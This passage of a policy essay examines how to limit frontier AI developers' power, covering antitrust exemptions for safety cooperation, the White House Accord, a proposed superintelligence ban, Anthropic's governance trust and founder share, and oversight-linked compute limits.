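Officials have shown little support for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson's comment that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the combination to keep out newcomers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for work on safety and has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also sees no need for an exemption, because the law doesn't prohibit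 genuine cooperation on safety.

This answer is convincing for some kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could share warnings about dangerous model behaviour in much the same way. But the 2014 policy doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it. Even if the Justice Department promised not to challenge such an agreement, customers could still sue.

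Critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would burden new companies with costs that only large, established ones can afford. The worry is reasonable even if the leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe, because a joint limit on speed would tend to preserve their positions.

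Gan suggests distinguishing agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. In Gan's model, a common rule moves compute from research to customers, so subscribers would get more service but wait longer for better models. The model doesn't include prices or consumer demand, so it can't show whether subscribers would be better off overall. Gan also doesn't claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless.

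A limit on the participants' combined market share would not solve the problem, because an agreement that covers more of the frontier can slow the race more effectively but also looks more like a cartel. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, reports that the research group ICLE has proposed a 25 percent market-share threshold for joint research and development. Even Meta and SpaceXAI would together slightly exceed that threshold if market share were measured as a share of the five leading developers' compute.

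A law that set the pace for all developers would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. It would also bind developers that refused to cooperate. Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main federal initiative so far, does not limit how much compute or capability one developer or coalition may hold. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor will assess the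 same controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will oversee the results.

According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

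Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord doesn't prescribe a common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns could raise antitrust concerns.

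The accord doesn't limit a company's speed, compute or capability lead. A signatory could double its share of the world's compute in a year and still comply. Auditors might notice if a company's internal models pulled far ahead, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish their findings. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles. If audits were compulsory, companies could no longer ignore them, but in Gan's model audits alone do not slow a race.

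### A proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November 2026 article in *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

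The bill would limit what AI can do, whoever owns it. A small laboratory would break the law by building a forbidden system, even though a company with most of the world's chips could comply by running only permitted ones. The bill would directly address the danger of an uncontrollable superintelligence and remove the largest prize in the race. It would do less to stop a company or government from gaining too much power by running huge numbers of permitted models.

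Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on capability doesn't weaken as algorithms improve. But regulators can measure compute before training starts, whereas they may not discover a dangerous ability until the model exists. The list of precursor traits is meant to give earlier warning. If the list is too broad, it will ban useful systems, and *Reason* argues that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If the list is too narrow, developers could come close to superintelligence without breaking the law.

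### Who controls Anthropic

A company's own rules can limit what its leaders do with their power. Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's share structure describes two unusual arrangements in the company's filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's shares, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote.

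These arrangements protect Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks for profit. If every other shareholder voted against the founders on an ordinary matter, the founders would still win by 50.1 to 49.9 percent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without the founders losing this control. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

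The same protection removes outside shareholders as a check on the founders, so the trust has to be the main check on them. Its power over the board matters because directors can normally replace a chief executive. If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees could try to elect directors who would stop it, but they would need to learn of the danger in time and be willing to confront the founders. Neither the trust nor the founders' share limits how much compute Anthropic may own or how far ahead it may get.

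The trust's power has no end date, but amendments can change it. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Under a rule like that, the founders' 50.1 percent would not be enough, but the founders and a group of large investors together might be able to weaken the trust. A check on the founders is much stronger if changing it requires the agreement of someone who gains nothing from the change.

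Company policies are easier to change than voting rights, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A government can override both, for example by taking over the company. The trust would then do little to stop officials from misusing the company's models.

### Should accountable developers be allowed more power?

Anthropic's standard for judging power suggests that the more outsiders can inspect and overrule a developer, the more compute or the longer a lead it may have. A company with a fifth of the world's compute might then be acceptable if evaluators worked inside it and courts could halt its training runs, but not if it kept its best models secret.

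In the earlier formula for resistance, the safe share depends on what fraction of everyone else's strength would oppose the leader. Good inspectors and independent courts could raise that fraction by exposing misconduct early and giving opponents a lawful way to act together. If they raised it from a quarter to a half, the safe share would rise from roughly 20 to 33 percent. Even perfect oversight could not raise the safe share above 50 percent.

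Slow oversight would lower the limit again. Suppose the safe share is 33 percent, a developer's share grows by a third each year, and outsiders need a year to notice a problem and act. They would have to step in at 25 percent. If the developer grew faster, they would have to respond more quickly or set a lower limit.

Power can destroy the accountability that justified it. A developer might get permission to grow while courts can still stop it, then use its new wealth to influence politicians and hire the best inspectors. It might also become so important to the army and the economy that no government would dare to shut it down. The permission might then be impossible to withdraw.

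Companies could also learn to look accountable without being accountable. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone can write requirements a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with AI safety laws.

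Regulators could reduce these problems by raising a developer's limit in small steps and making each increase expire unless they renewed it. They would also need a means of enforcement that the developer didn't control, such as the supply of new chips while the developer still needed more. These steps would do little to prevent honest mistakes, because a developer and its inspectors could both believe that a dangerous model was safe.

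A drill could show whether the checks on a developer still work. Before allowing the developer to grow, a court could order it, without warning, to stop a large training run, and inspectors could time how long the chips take to go idle. If the developer found a way to keep them running, it would already have too much power.
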